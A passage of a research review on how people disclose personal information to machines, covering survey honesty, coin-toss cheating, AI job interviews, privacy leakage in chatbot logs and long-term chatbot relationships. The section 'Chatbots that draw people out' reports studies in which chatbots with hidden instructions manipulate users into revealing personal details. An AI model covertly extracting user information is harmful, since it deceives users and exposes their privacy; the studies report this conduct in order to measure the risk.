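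Whether a machine looks or sounds human seems to matter less than whether it responds. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not make people hold back, although the interviewer's presence in the room did. The picture of a woman on Stock and colleagues' chatbot may be an exception, because it seemed to make people more eager to look good.

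If responsiveness inhibits people, chatbots built on language models could lose some of the advantage that older computer forms had. These chatbots pick up on details, ask follow-up questions and remember what someone said ten minutes earlier. The agents of 2018 could do little of this, yet they measurably affected people's answers.

### Interviews by language models

Researchers have begun to use language models as interviewers, though they have tested the quality of the interviews more than the honesty of the answers. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built a text-based interviewer and asked trained sociologists to judge its transcripts. The sociologists considered the interviews comparable to those an average human expert could have conducted through the same kind of chat window. In one application, 466 Americans discussed what gave their lives meaning and wrote 142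 percent more words than people typically wrote in a plain text box.

Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. Some of those who preferred an AI interviewer to a human one said that it did not judge them. This is some reason to expect candour, because voters for unpopular parties often hide their choice from pollsters. But their answers don't show that they told the AI anything they would have kept from a person, and the 142 percent figure comes from comparing the AI with an empty text box, where nobody asks follow-up questions.

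Follow-up data are a better check on sincerity. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an earlier project by Chopra and Haaland, who had an AI ask people why they did or did not buy shares. The answers predicted the choices people reported eight months later, so respondents were not just saying whatever came to mind. However, a person who wanted to look prudent could have told the same story both times.

In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an interviewer that introduced itself as an AI call 104 members of an American survey panel in April 2025. Seventy people picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished the survey. In a follow-up call, most of those the team reached said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. The people who most disliked the idea of talking to an AI had probably hung up already. On the other hand,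 a human interviewer made the follow-up call, and some respondents may have been too polite to tell her that they preferred the AI.

To test honesty, researchers could randomly assign people to answer the same sensitive questions from either an AI or a human interviewer, then check the answers against records. They would also need a third group to answer on a plain web form. If people admitted more to the AI than to the human but less than on the form, the AI's conversation would be making them less candid.

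### Ten coin tosses

In a survey, the main reward for lying is looking better. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, studied what happens when a lie also earns money. In their first experiment, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results. Each successful toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about 2 dollars), and a table showed in advance whether heads or tails would count. Nobody else could see the coin, so a student could report ten successes and collect 20 francs without any risk of being caught.

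The team varied only how students reported the tosses. Some called the experimenter on Skype with the camera off, and some typed to the experimenter in a chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. In all four conditions, the experimenters knew the students' names and told them there would be no follow-up questions.

The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how much lying there was. An honest group should report success on about half its tosses. If people never lie to their own disadvantage, and they misreport a share m of their unsuccessful tosses, the reported success rate p is:

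p = 0.5 + 0.5 × m, so m = 2p − 1

For example, students on the automated line reported success on 60.1 percent of tosses, which gives a cheating rate of 2 × 0.601 − 1, or 20.2 percent.

| How students reported | Listener | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skype call | Person | 7.6% |
| Skype chat | Person | 11.8% |
| Automated voice line | Machine | 20.2% |
| Online form | Machine | 23.4% |

By these estimates, 100 students with about 500 unsuccessful tosses between them would misreport 38 to a person on a call and 117 on a form. Cheating on this scale is common but modest, since the researchers paid only about 1.60 francs more per student with the form than with the call. Whether students spoke or typed to a person made no significant difference, and the recorded human voice did little to keep them honest.

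If all students were honest, 5.5 percent should get eight or more successes by chance. When students reported to a person, 8.4 percent claimed such a result, compared with 20.9 percent of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which look ordinary, were more common than chance would predict, by about the same amount in both groups. This suggests that students were willing to cheat a person a little but avoided numbers that would make the person suspicious.

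Fear of punishment fits the results less well. If students had worried about losing their payment, those who disliked risk should have cheated less, but students' attitudes to risk did not predict what they reported. Anonymity can't explain the difference either, because the experimenters had everyone's name. In a separate survey, 156 people who imagined taking part expected to feel much less of a human presence on the automated line than on the call, and to care less about the experimenter's opinion of them.

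In a second experiment, 380 new students tossed coins, reported the results on a form, and then chose whether to report a second round by form or by call. They split almost evenly, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in the first round. Dishonest students seem to have known that lying to a machine would be easier.

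The main difference held up when the team repeated the call and the form a year later, with almost identical success rates. Two earlier studies by other researchers found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues reply that those studies changed the listener and the medium at the same time. The criticism is fair but doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the choice between speech and text hardly mattered in their own experiment. The machines were an online form and a set of recordings from 2013 and 2014, so the results don't show how much people would cheat a program that could comment on their luck.

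### When the machine is the judge

Applicants have another reason to be less honest when a machine decides who gets a job. They care a great deal about their scores, even if they don't fear personal judgment from a program.

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people who thought an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed that an AI values analysis more. They were still trying to make a good impression, but not the same one they would try to make on a person. An applicant who is both analytical and warm can do this without lying, simply by leaving out her warmth. An employer who wants warm staff may then reject her even though she suits the job.

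In another 2025 study, Dukanovic and Krpan compared a chatbot's assessment of job candidates' personalities with a conventional questionnaire. The chatbot's scores were less affected by social desirability bias, but they did not significantly predict how people performed in practice. A chatbot can therefore make flattering answers harder to give and still measure personality no better. Someone who can't see which trait a question is about has trouble faking that trait, and may also fail to give the information an employer needs.

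In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), the economist Brian Jabarian describes the largest trial of AI job interviews, an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed others, but recruiters made all the hiring decisions. When applicants had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. The trial did not measure honesty, and this figure doesn't show that applicants hoped to deceive the AI, because Jabarian thinks its constant availability was one of the main reasons they chose it.

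The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers. Among people who accepted a job, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to still be there after 30 days. If applicants had lied to the AI much more often about things like whether they could manage the commute, we might expect more of them to leave early. However, the AI also covered more topics than the recruiters did, which could have improved hiring enough to hide the effects of some extra lying. The applicants also knew that a person would review the interview, so they still had a human audience.

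### Why people confess and cheat more

The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that people care less about looking bad in front of a machine. The wish to look good is the main reason to lie in a survey about drugs, but one of the main reasons to report coin tosses honestly. If a machine weakens that wish, people should admit to more drug use in the survey and cheat more on the coin tosses.

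A small model shows how the same change can have both effects. Suppose people choose the answer with the highest value:

Value of an answer = G − M − S × D

G is what the speaker gains from the answer, M is how much lying bothers them, D is how bad the answer looks, and S is how much they care about the listener's opinion. In this example, which uses invented numbers, S is 1 for a human listener and 0.2 for a machine, and M is 2 for any lie and 0 for the truth.

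Suppose a survey asks someone who has used cocaine whether they have. Admitting it looks bad (D = 5), denying it looks fine (D = 0), and neither answer brings any reward. Denying it is worth −2 whether a person or a machine is asking. Admitting it is worth −5 with a person, so they deny it, but only −1 with a machine, so they admit it.

Now suppose someone with five successful coin tosses considers claiming nine. Telling the truth is worth 0 to them and the money from lying is worth 4, but the claim looks suspicious (D = 5). Lying to a person is worth 4 − 2 − 5 = −3, so they tell the truth. Lying to a machine is worth 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so they lie.

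People may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine, which would fit the lower moral engagement that Zhou and colleagues found in their review, but reduced guilt can't explain both results by itself. In the model, it would mean that a machine reduces M instead of S. That would explain the cheating, but it would also make it easier to deny using cocaine, so people should admit to less on a computer, whereas they tend to admit to more.

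The explanation also fits the evidence on which machines reduce cheating. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot or an on-screen character than when alone, if it signalled that it was aware of what they were doing, even when it could not intervene. In Zurich, a recorded voice, which can't notice anything, hardly reduced cheating. The responsive agents in the work by Schuetzler and colleagues seemed to take in what people told them, and people gave them more flattering answers. A machine that seems to pay attention may therefore discourage both candid answers and fraud. A clinic that wants to know how much patients drink might do best with a plain form, while an insurer that handles theft claims might prefer a program that comments on the details.

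Often the truth is both embarrassing and expensive. Suppose Ines applies for life insurance, and the form asks whether she takes antidepressants. She does, and she expects that saying so will raise her premium. If admitting it looks as bad as admitting the cocaine use did, she will tell the machine the truth only if the higher premium matters to her less than half as much as the discomfort of lying. If it matters more than that, she will lie to the machine, just as she would to a person. The survey experiments can't show how often this happens, because their participants had no premium to pay.

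## Do people intend everything they disclose to a machine?

Ines knows she is disclosing her medication when she lists it on an insurance form. She may not have noticed that she also disclosed it when she pasted an email mentioning it into a chatbot to make the email sound more professional.

Intent requires both awareness, meaning that people know they are disclosing something, and control, meaning that they choose to. A patient who has to list her medications before an operation is aware of what she is disclosing but has little choice. Someone who gossips in a lift with the intercom on chooses what to say but doesn't know who can hear.

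At lunch with Rob, Ines can see who is listening and has a fair idea of how he will take what she says. With a chatbot, she may include a personal detail without noticing because she is thinking about the task. She may not realise what a model can infer from the rest of her message, or that someone designed its friendly questions to get her to say more. She also can't see who else will read the conversation.

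### Details that come with the task

Joanna, the scheduling assistant with a hidden operator, did very little to encourage people to share personal things, yet most of its users disclosed something. Ferland and colleagues found a little over two likely disclosures per session. People kept making them throughout the four sessions, so novelty alone doesn't explain them. Individual totals ranged from none to 37. Some people may have taken Joanna's questions about how events had gone as an invitation to talk. The transcripts don't show whether people noticed that they were saying something personal.

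People often include personal details in material they want a chatbot to work on. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied samples from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Commercial software detected identifying information, such as names and email addresses, in more than 70 percent of queries. Almost 15 percent touched on sensitive topics that the software does not look for, including drug use and sexual preferences.

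Most of the hits behind the 70 percent figure were names of people and organisations. Many WildChat users asked for stories, and the software can't distinguish a fictional Sofia from a real neighbour, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of self-disclosure. The results for particular tasks are more informative. Identifying information appeared in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests, though neither task has an obvious need for it. Someone who wants a letter translated will usually paste in the names too, and a programmer may leave an email address or an access key in the code. One user's text included a real passport number.

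WildChat's users may also have been unusual. They got free access in return for letting researchers share their conversations, which should have made them more careful. But some may have chosen the service to hide requests that could have got them banned by OpenAI, which would make sensitive topics more common.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by asking 300 people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. When these people wrote their messages, they did not know that researchers would read them, although those with the most to hide probably did not volunteer. GPT-4o found personal data in 35 percent of conversations and 22 percent of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). These rates are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79 percent accurate in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

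More than half of the conversations about drafting emails or looking for a job contained personal data, about the same share as conversations about health (51 percent). Job applicants know that they are supplying a work history, because an application needs one, but they may think of it as something they are telling the employer rather than the machine.

People rarely set out to describe themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed 1.24 million ChatGPT messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged 34.5 percent of the messages as containing personal information. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, while only 1.5 percent gave the user's age and 0.3 percent their gender.

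Some of these details are about other people. Information about family and friends was among the most common kinds of personal data in the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied. If Ines pastes in a message from her sister and asks how to reply, her sister confided in Ines but did not choose to tell a chatbot anything.

### What a model can work out

Even someone who checks every message for personal details can reveal facts she never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who complains online about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". The writer meant only to complain about traffic, but GPT-4 correctly guessed that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

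Staab and colleagues gave nine language models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had them infer up to eight facts about each writer, including location, age, income and relationship status. The best model was right about 85 percent of the time with its first guess and 95 percent with its first three. The team estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. The models could still make many of the inferences after commercial anonymising software had removed personal details, because they also used clues such as regional slang.

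However, the correct answers came from the researchers' reading of the profiles, not from the Reddit users, so the 85 percent measures how often a model agreed with careful human readers. The comments also came from forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, and the researchers placed 872 of the 1,184 facts they identified in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The overall figure is therefore only a rough guide to how well the models handled subtle clues like the hook turn.

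Zaman and Garimella later tested whether a language model could infer personal details from actual chatbot histories. They first had the model, Llama 3.3, remove messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. They then had it guess each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages, and compared its guesses with what 1,057 users had reported about themselves. The table gives the model's F1 scores, which combine how often a guess is right with how many of the true cases it finds, with 1 being a perfect score.

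| | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

For at least half of the users, the model correctly guessed country or gender from the first 5 percent of the history and did not change its guess as it read more. The result for country may be less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians often revealed theirs by writing in Portuguese. Zaman and Garimella are also inconsistent in describing their removal of place names, so the model may still have seen messages about buses in Lagos, for example.

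The errors followed stereotypes. Llama tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It failed to identify half of the women as women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. A woman who asks about Linux has no control over what the model guesses, right or wrong. She may keep her gender private by accident, but an advertiser who relies on the wrong guess will treat her as a man.

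Search histories can also reveal more than people intend to disclose. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian users. The chats were best for guessing age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

Users' reactions show whether they expected such inferences. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each user rated about twelve inferences, half chosen by the user and half chosen by the tool as especially sensitive. Users considered 77 percent of them accurate. Most users were curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

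Users were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that surprised them. These got an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive conclusions they had expected. One woman, on seeing a conclusion about her perseverance through a difficult period, said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI." She had typed all the messages herself, but until then she had not known how much they revealed together. The two groups of conclusions are small (23 surprising and 12 expected), and users with less experience of AI might have been more surprised.

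Monteiro and colleagues give an example much like Ines's email, in which someone asks a model for help with a note requesting sick leave. The model might infer the writer's role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. If Ines deleted the sentence about sertraline, the late figures and the sleepless nights would still suggest that something was wrong.

### Chatbots that draw people out

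A chatbot can also ask for information it doesn't have. Staab and colleagues simulated one that made friendly conversation while following hidden instructions to find out details such as where the user lived and how old they were. The users were also simulated, so the test could not show how real people would respond.

Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, report a randomised trial with 502 people. Some talked to ordinary chatbots and others to chatbots that the researchers had instructed, in several ways, to extract personal information. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more of it. The most effective strategies relied on people's tendency to share information as part of relating to someone, and kept users' sense of risk low.

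These participants typed their own answers and could have refused, so they had some control. But they did not know the purpose of the questions, which a person needs to know to judge whether an answer is safe. Ines may give the same answer about her childhood to Rob, who wants to get to know her, and to a fraudster, who wants to guess her passwords, but she would not have answered the fraudster if she had known the purpose of the question. The trial shows that malicious chatbots can work, but it does not measure how common they are. Its participants may also have been less careful than usual because they trusted the researchers to look after their data.

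Ordinary product design may have a similar effect even when no one plans to extract information. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised language models, found that people shared more opinions and personal experiences with a model that had a memory than with a control model. A company might add memory only to save users from repeating themselves.

Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 26 percent of turns when ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, such as saying it was glad, and in 20 percent when it did not. Personal data appeared in about 60 percent of conversations in which users took up one of its suggestions or questions, compared with about 40 percent of those in which they ignored them all. Neither comparison shows that ChatGPT's behaviour caused the disclosure. ChatGPT may express more sympathy when someone has just described a problem, and a longer conversation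 has more chances to include both an accepted suggestion and a personal detail.

### The company in the conversation

Whatever people tell a chatbot that runs on a company's computers, they also tell the company. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI in February and March 2025. They distinguish between horizontal privacy, which concerns the conversation partner, and vertical privacy, which concerns the institution that holds the data. When two friends use a messaging app, the friend and the company are separate, but the company itself runs a companion chatbot.

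Many interviewees confided in the companion but were guarded towards the company that made it. One said of her Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody", meaning that it had no friends to gossip with. Another said, "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns". Users talked about their health, families and relationships but often withheld photographs, full names or social security numbers, and four used fake names.

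The two attitudes are compatible if users worry mainly about a company connecting their secrets to them. But users did not always judge the company separately from the character. One user was more careful with ChatGPT than with her companion, partly because the companion felt like a person, although a company holds the data in both cases. Another said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake" with a friendly companion. Several were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it would learn too much from them.

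Fake names also make honesty harder to measure. Suppose Ines tells an AI companion that her name is Anna and then describes her insomnia truthfully. A researcher who checked her facts would find a lie, although she told it so that she could be honest about the rest. Researchers therefore need to assess names and addresses separately from the experiences people describe, at least when people have an obvious reason to hide their identity.

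What people tell a chatbot may reach others besides the company that runs it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and that many people have trouble finding the setting. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations. In a proposed class action, two users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

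Court orders may also require companies to keep conversations, as Zaman and Garimella point out, and courts can order people to hand them over. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to surrender notes on his legal defence that he had drafted with Anthropic's chatbot Claude (Arshad, 2026, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*). The law usually protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. One order doesn't settle how other courts will treat chats, but it shows that prosecutors can obtain what someone wrote with a chatbot that felt like a private adviser.

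Chat histories are still rarely used as evidence in court. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years, some criminal and some civil. Karnam and colleagues cite an OpenAI study's estimate that 10 percent of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025. Even if the Post missed most cases, the chance that an average user's chats will appear in court is tiny. It is much higher for someone already under investigation or getting divorced, and such people may have the most reason to confide in a chatbot.

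### A cost that comes later

In social penetration theory, people adjust their forecast of how further disclosure will go after each thing they disclose. This works reasonably well when the main risk comes from the listener. If Rob repeats a small secret, Ines learns not to trust him with a large one. But she can't tell from a chatbot's kind reply whether its maker will suffer a data breach, sell advertising or receive a court order.

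Her forecast for a disclosure to a chatbot might look like this:

Forecast = R − C − w × p × L

R is the immediate reward, C is the immediate cost, p is the probability of later harm, L is the size of that harm, and w is the weight Ines gives it, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose that telling a chatbot about a mistake at work has a reward of 2 for her and no immediate cost. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her employer will eventually see the conversation, and the harm to her if that happens is 4,000. If she gives the later harm full weight, the forecast is 2 − 4 = −2, and she keeps quiet. If she gives it only a quarter of that weight, the forecast is 2 − 1 = 1, and she confides.

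The numbers are invented, but the example shows why experience may not correct Ines. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the harm doesn't happen and the outcome is 2, better than the 1 she forecast. She could therefore become more confident with every conversation while the risk stayed the same.

The harm can also grow after Ines has spoken. If Rob betrays her, he can reveal only what he remembers of what she told him, but a leaked chat history can contain years of conversations word for word. Better models may infer more from her old messages than any model could when she wrote them, and a company can find new uses for the messages. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, distinguishes keeping information from having permission to use it in a particular way. Ines may be happy for a chatbot to use its record of her insomnia when she asks about coffee, but not to help an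 advertiser sell her sleeping pills.

### Users who know the risk

Many users know that a company holds their conversations, and some consider the exchange fair. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues valued help with emails more than the privacy given up for it: "I've basically, like, consented and signed away that violation." Several of the companion users trusted the provider or thought their data too unimportant to worry about, while others withheld identifying details to reduce the risk. These users explained their choices, so it would be wrong to treat them all as careless.

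In the "privacy paradox", people who say they worry about privacy still disclose sensitive information for convenience (*Power of Words*, 2025). They may want the benefit more than privacy. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) was concerned about how much people tell chatbots, but had told ChatGPT about insecurities and fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Typing a long message when overwhelmed made the student feel that someone was listening.

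People who know about a risk in general may not think of it while they are working. Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers supplied documents containing made-up personal details and asked the students to treat them as real or as their own, without mentioning that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of considering privacy, and none changed details to protect anyone or looked for the privacy settings.

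In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive information. The student could use it to remove each item, make it less specific or replace it with a false one. Of the nine students who tried to send such information, three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Most therefore disclosed less once they noticed what they were about to send, which suggests that they had not deliberately accepted the risk in their earlier disclosures.

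However, the panel also made it fairly clear what the researchers were interested in, and the students may have wanted to please them. They might have been more careful in the first session if the bank details had been their own. Their reasons in the second session were mostly practical. They kept details the chatbot seemed to need and removed the rest. Some chose false details so that the text would still make sense, but gave up on them when the panel replaced every name with the same one.

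Some protective choices also rested on doubtful assumptions. One student stopped disguising details after opting out of model training and turning off the chatbot's memory, because the company had promised not to train on the data. Opting out of training does not necessarily stop a company from storing a conversation, or a court from demanding it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that users may also assume a chatbot has to protect their confidences as a therapist would. People who believe this are choosing to disclose, but they expect a protection they don't have.

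People can be comfortable with one party using what they disclose and less comfortable with another. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with different parties using the conclusions drawn from their chats. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had agreed to terms that allow it to disclose prompts to third parties (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Whether or not that counts as consent in law, clicking "agree" when opening an account is weak evidence that a user meant advertisers to learn about the insomnia she mentioned two years later.

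## Does disclosure to a machine deepen with time and exchange?

According to social penetration theory, disclosure should deepen gradually over repeated conversations, and people should answer a disclosure with one of similar intimacy. Researchers can test both predictions with machines. Neither has to hold if people treat a chatbot like a stranger on a train, in whom they might confide right away because they don't expect to meet again. Most experiments on disclosure to machines involve a single conversation, so they can't show whether disclosure deepens over repeated ones.

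### Seven conversations with Mitsuku

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, talk to the chatbot Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. Mitsuku had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize, an award for the most human-like chatbot. After each of the seven conversations, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own disclosure, how intimate the conversation felt, how empathetic the chatbot seemed and how much they liked it.

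The ratings fell from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship stayed low. People liked the novelty of the first conversation, but after that they found Mitsuku predictable and enjoyed it less.

This fall in disclosure suggests that continuing to talk is not enough to make people disclose more. Altman and Taylor did not claim that it was, and argued that people go deeper only if their last disclosure went about as well as they expected. Someone who finds each conversation duller than the last has good reason to say less, so the theory can explain the fall, but it could have explained a rise just as easily. To test it, researchers have to measure how rewarding people find the conversations and check whether disclosure rises and falls with that reward.

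Mitsuku was also poorly suited to a developing relationship. Croes and her colleagues later analysed some of the transcripts in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), where they explain that social chatbots usually couldn't refer back to earlier conversations and often gave everyone the same scripted answers. Forgetting earlier conversations would probably hinder friendships between people too.

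### Twelve weeks with Replika

Studies of people who chose their chatbot had different results. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021), in *My Chatbot Companion*, interviewed 18 people who had established relationships with Replika, a companion chatbot. Marita Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), combines these interviews with two 12-week studies of people who had recently started using Replika. In one, 25 users gave interviews, and in the other, 28 users answered questionnaires every two weeks. Some people took part in both 12-week studies.

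The established users described exploring emotional subjects with Replika early on, which in the theory's terms means they hurried through the orientation stage. Later they often talked to it less but still valued the relationship. The newer users' relationships formed more gradually and mostly as the theory predicts, although people varied a lot in when they began to disclose. The two accounts may differ because the established users were looking back on relationships that had worked out, and may have forgotten some of the early small talk. The interviews with established users also left out people who had given up on Replika after a fortnight.

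The questionnaire study examined disclosure most closely. Users talked to Replika about a wide range of subjects, from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured. In the onion model, breadth should shrink only when two people drift apart. Perhaps users worked out which subjects Replika handled well and kept to those.

The depth of disclosure developed in at least four ways, depending on the rewards and costs users perceived. The rewards included better self-understanding, and the costs included technical limitations and instability. An average across users would hide these differences, but each pattern is based on only a few of the 28 people.

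Users also found some conversations about daily activities, play and fantasy personal, though a coder might consider them shallow. Suppose Ines tells Replika every evening what she cooked. The sailors who rated topics for intimacy in the 1960s would have rated this low, but it may feel intimate to her if nobody else asks about her day. She might therefore disagree with a coder, who would conclude from her messages that her disclosure had never deepened.

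Several differences could explain why Replika users became attached while the people in Tilburg got bored with Mitsuku. Replika users had chosen a companion, could talk to it whenever they liked, and could leave if they found it dull, whereas the people in Tilburg talked to Mitsuku on a schedule. Replika is also designed for companionship, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the software and how much from the people.

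*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that results depend on who the participants are. In the study, 110 users of AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How they saw their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who already have a companion evidently bring expectations with them, and might have grown closer to Mitsuku than the students did. Their results are also a poor guide to how other people would respond to the same chatbot.

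The 2024 thesis *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* also notes that laboratory studies of groups and studies that follow individual users contradict each other. It argues that group averages describe friendship poorly, and uses eleven case studies instead. Case studies can show how differently relationships develop, but not which course is typical.

### Language models, day after day

More recent studies assign people to talk to language models, which can hold a conversation far better than Mitsuku could. Because the participants didn't choose the chatbot, any deepening of disclosure is less likely to come from a prior wish for a companion.

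In the largest study, *Tailored to you*, 992 people had a 15-to-20-minute conversation with a chatbot on each of five consecutive days. Each day had an assigned topic about relationships with other people, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. Participants rated the conversations as deeper and more intimate over time, by 0.11 of a point per session. Software also counted the disclosures in their messages, which rose by about 0.16 per session with a chatbot that remembered nothing from earlier days and by about 0.25 with one that did. From the first day to the fifth, that adds up to 0.6 and 1.0 more disclosures, compared with averages of 3.0 and 3.3.

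People told the chatbot without memory more over time, even though it knew no more about them on the fifth day than on the first. This is especially relevant to the theory because it means disclosure can increase without the listener getting to know the speaker, perhaps because the speaker finds that nothing bad happens. By the end of the study, participants were also more accepting of people telling AI systems intimate things (by 0.74 of a point). But they may partly have learned what kind of conversation the researchers wanted. The additional effect of memory comes from an exploratory analysis, and people who talked to the chatbot with memory didn't rate their own disclosure as any deeper.

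In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations with InteLLA, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each conversation lasted about five minutes, and InteLLA could retrieve things the student had said on earlier days. Students rated five aspects of the relationship after each session. The only rating that rose reliably was how comfortable they felt talking about a wide range of topics and about personal matters. It rose by 0.08 of a point per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 over the ten sessions.

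The students became more comfortable confiding in InteLLA, but their sense of familiarity with it hardly changed. This fits poorly with social penetration theory, in which people disclose more as they grow closer.

Sumida and colleagues also tested what predicted comfort in the next session. In simplified form, their model was:

Comfort next time = usual level + b × today's rating + r × comfort today + trend

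The model includes each student's usual comfort, because some people are always more comfortable than others, and today's comfort, because one comfortable session tends to follow another. The coefficient b then shows whether another of today's ratings, such as enjoyment, helps predict comfort in the next session. For enjoyment, b was 0.28, so a student who enjoyed a session one point more tended to be about a quarter of a point more comfortable the next time. For feeling remembered, b was 0.17. How natural and pleasant the conversation felt strongly affected enjoyment on the same day but did not directly predict comfort in the next session.

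The enjoyment result is close to what Altman and Taylor described, because a rewarding exchange came before greater readiness to disclose. But nobody varied enjoyment experimentally, so a good mood that lasted two days could also explain it. People may also be comfortable with personal subjects without disclosing anything about them.

Memory failures could have lasting effects. One student said that after InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated its questions, the student treated it "more as speaking practice" than as a relationship. Comfort dropped sharply in only 18 of 202 transitions between sessions, and it returned to its earlier level after 13 of those drops. Ten sessions are too few to establish the cycles of openness and withdrawal in Altman's revised theory, though the recoveries look a little like them. Unusually low ratings also tend to be followed by more ordinary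 ones anyway.

Better language alone doesn't guarantee that disclosure deepens. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), Kian, Zong and colleagues had 26 students do daily exercises at home for two weeks with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Fourteen had a small crocheted robot that spoke the model's messages and moved its head, and twelve had only a chatbot. Trained students coded each reply for personal opinions, judgements and emotions. On this measure, the share of highly intimate replies rose from 27 to 42 percent with the robot between the first and last day, and fell from 20 to 12 percent with the chatbot. The share that revealed intimate facts did not change significantly in either group.

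The fall with the chatbot resembles the one with Mitsuku, even though GPT-3.5 was much more flexible. A robot in the room may hold people's attention longer, or its novelty may take more than two weeks to wear off. With so few students and a comparison of only two days, one or two people could have changed the percentages considerably.

In another study with a robot, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers spoke to the humanoid robot Pepper for about 2.8 seconds longer with each session. They also rated their disclosure slightly higher, by 0.05 of a point per session. Session number and the model's other fixed effect together explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, while differences between people explained most of it.

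| Study | Machine | People | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croes and Antheunis | Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot | 118, assigned | 7 conversations in 3 weeks | Ratings of disclosure fell |
| Skjuve's thesis | Replika, a companion chatbot | 28 recent users | 12 weeks | Breadth sometimes narrowed; depth took at least four courses |
| *Tailored to you* | Language model, with or without personalisation | 992, assigned | 5 days | Ratings of depth and number of disclosures rose slightly |
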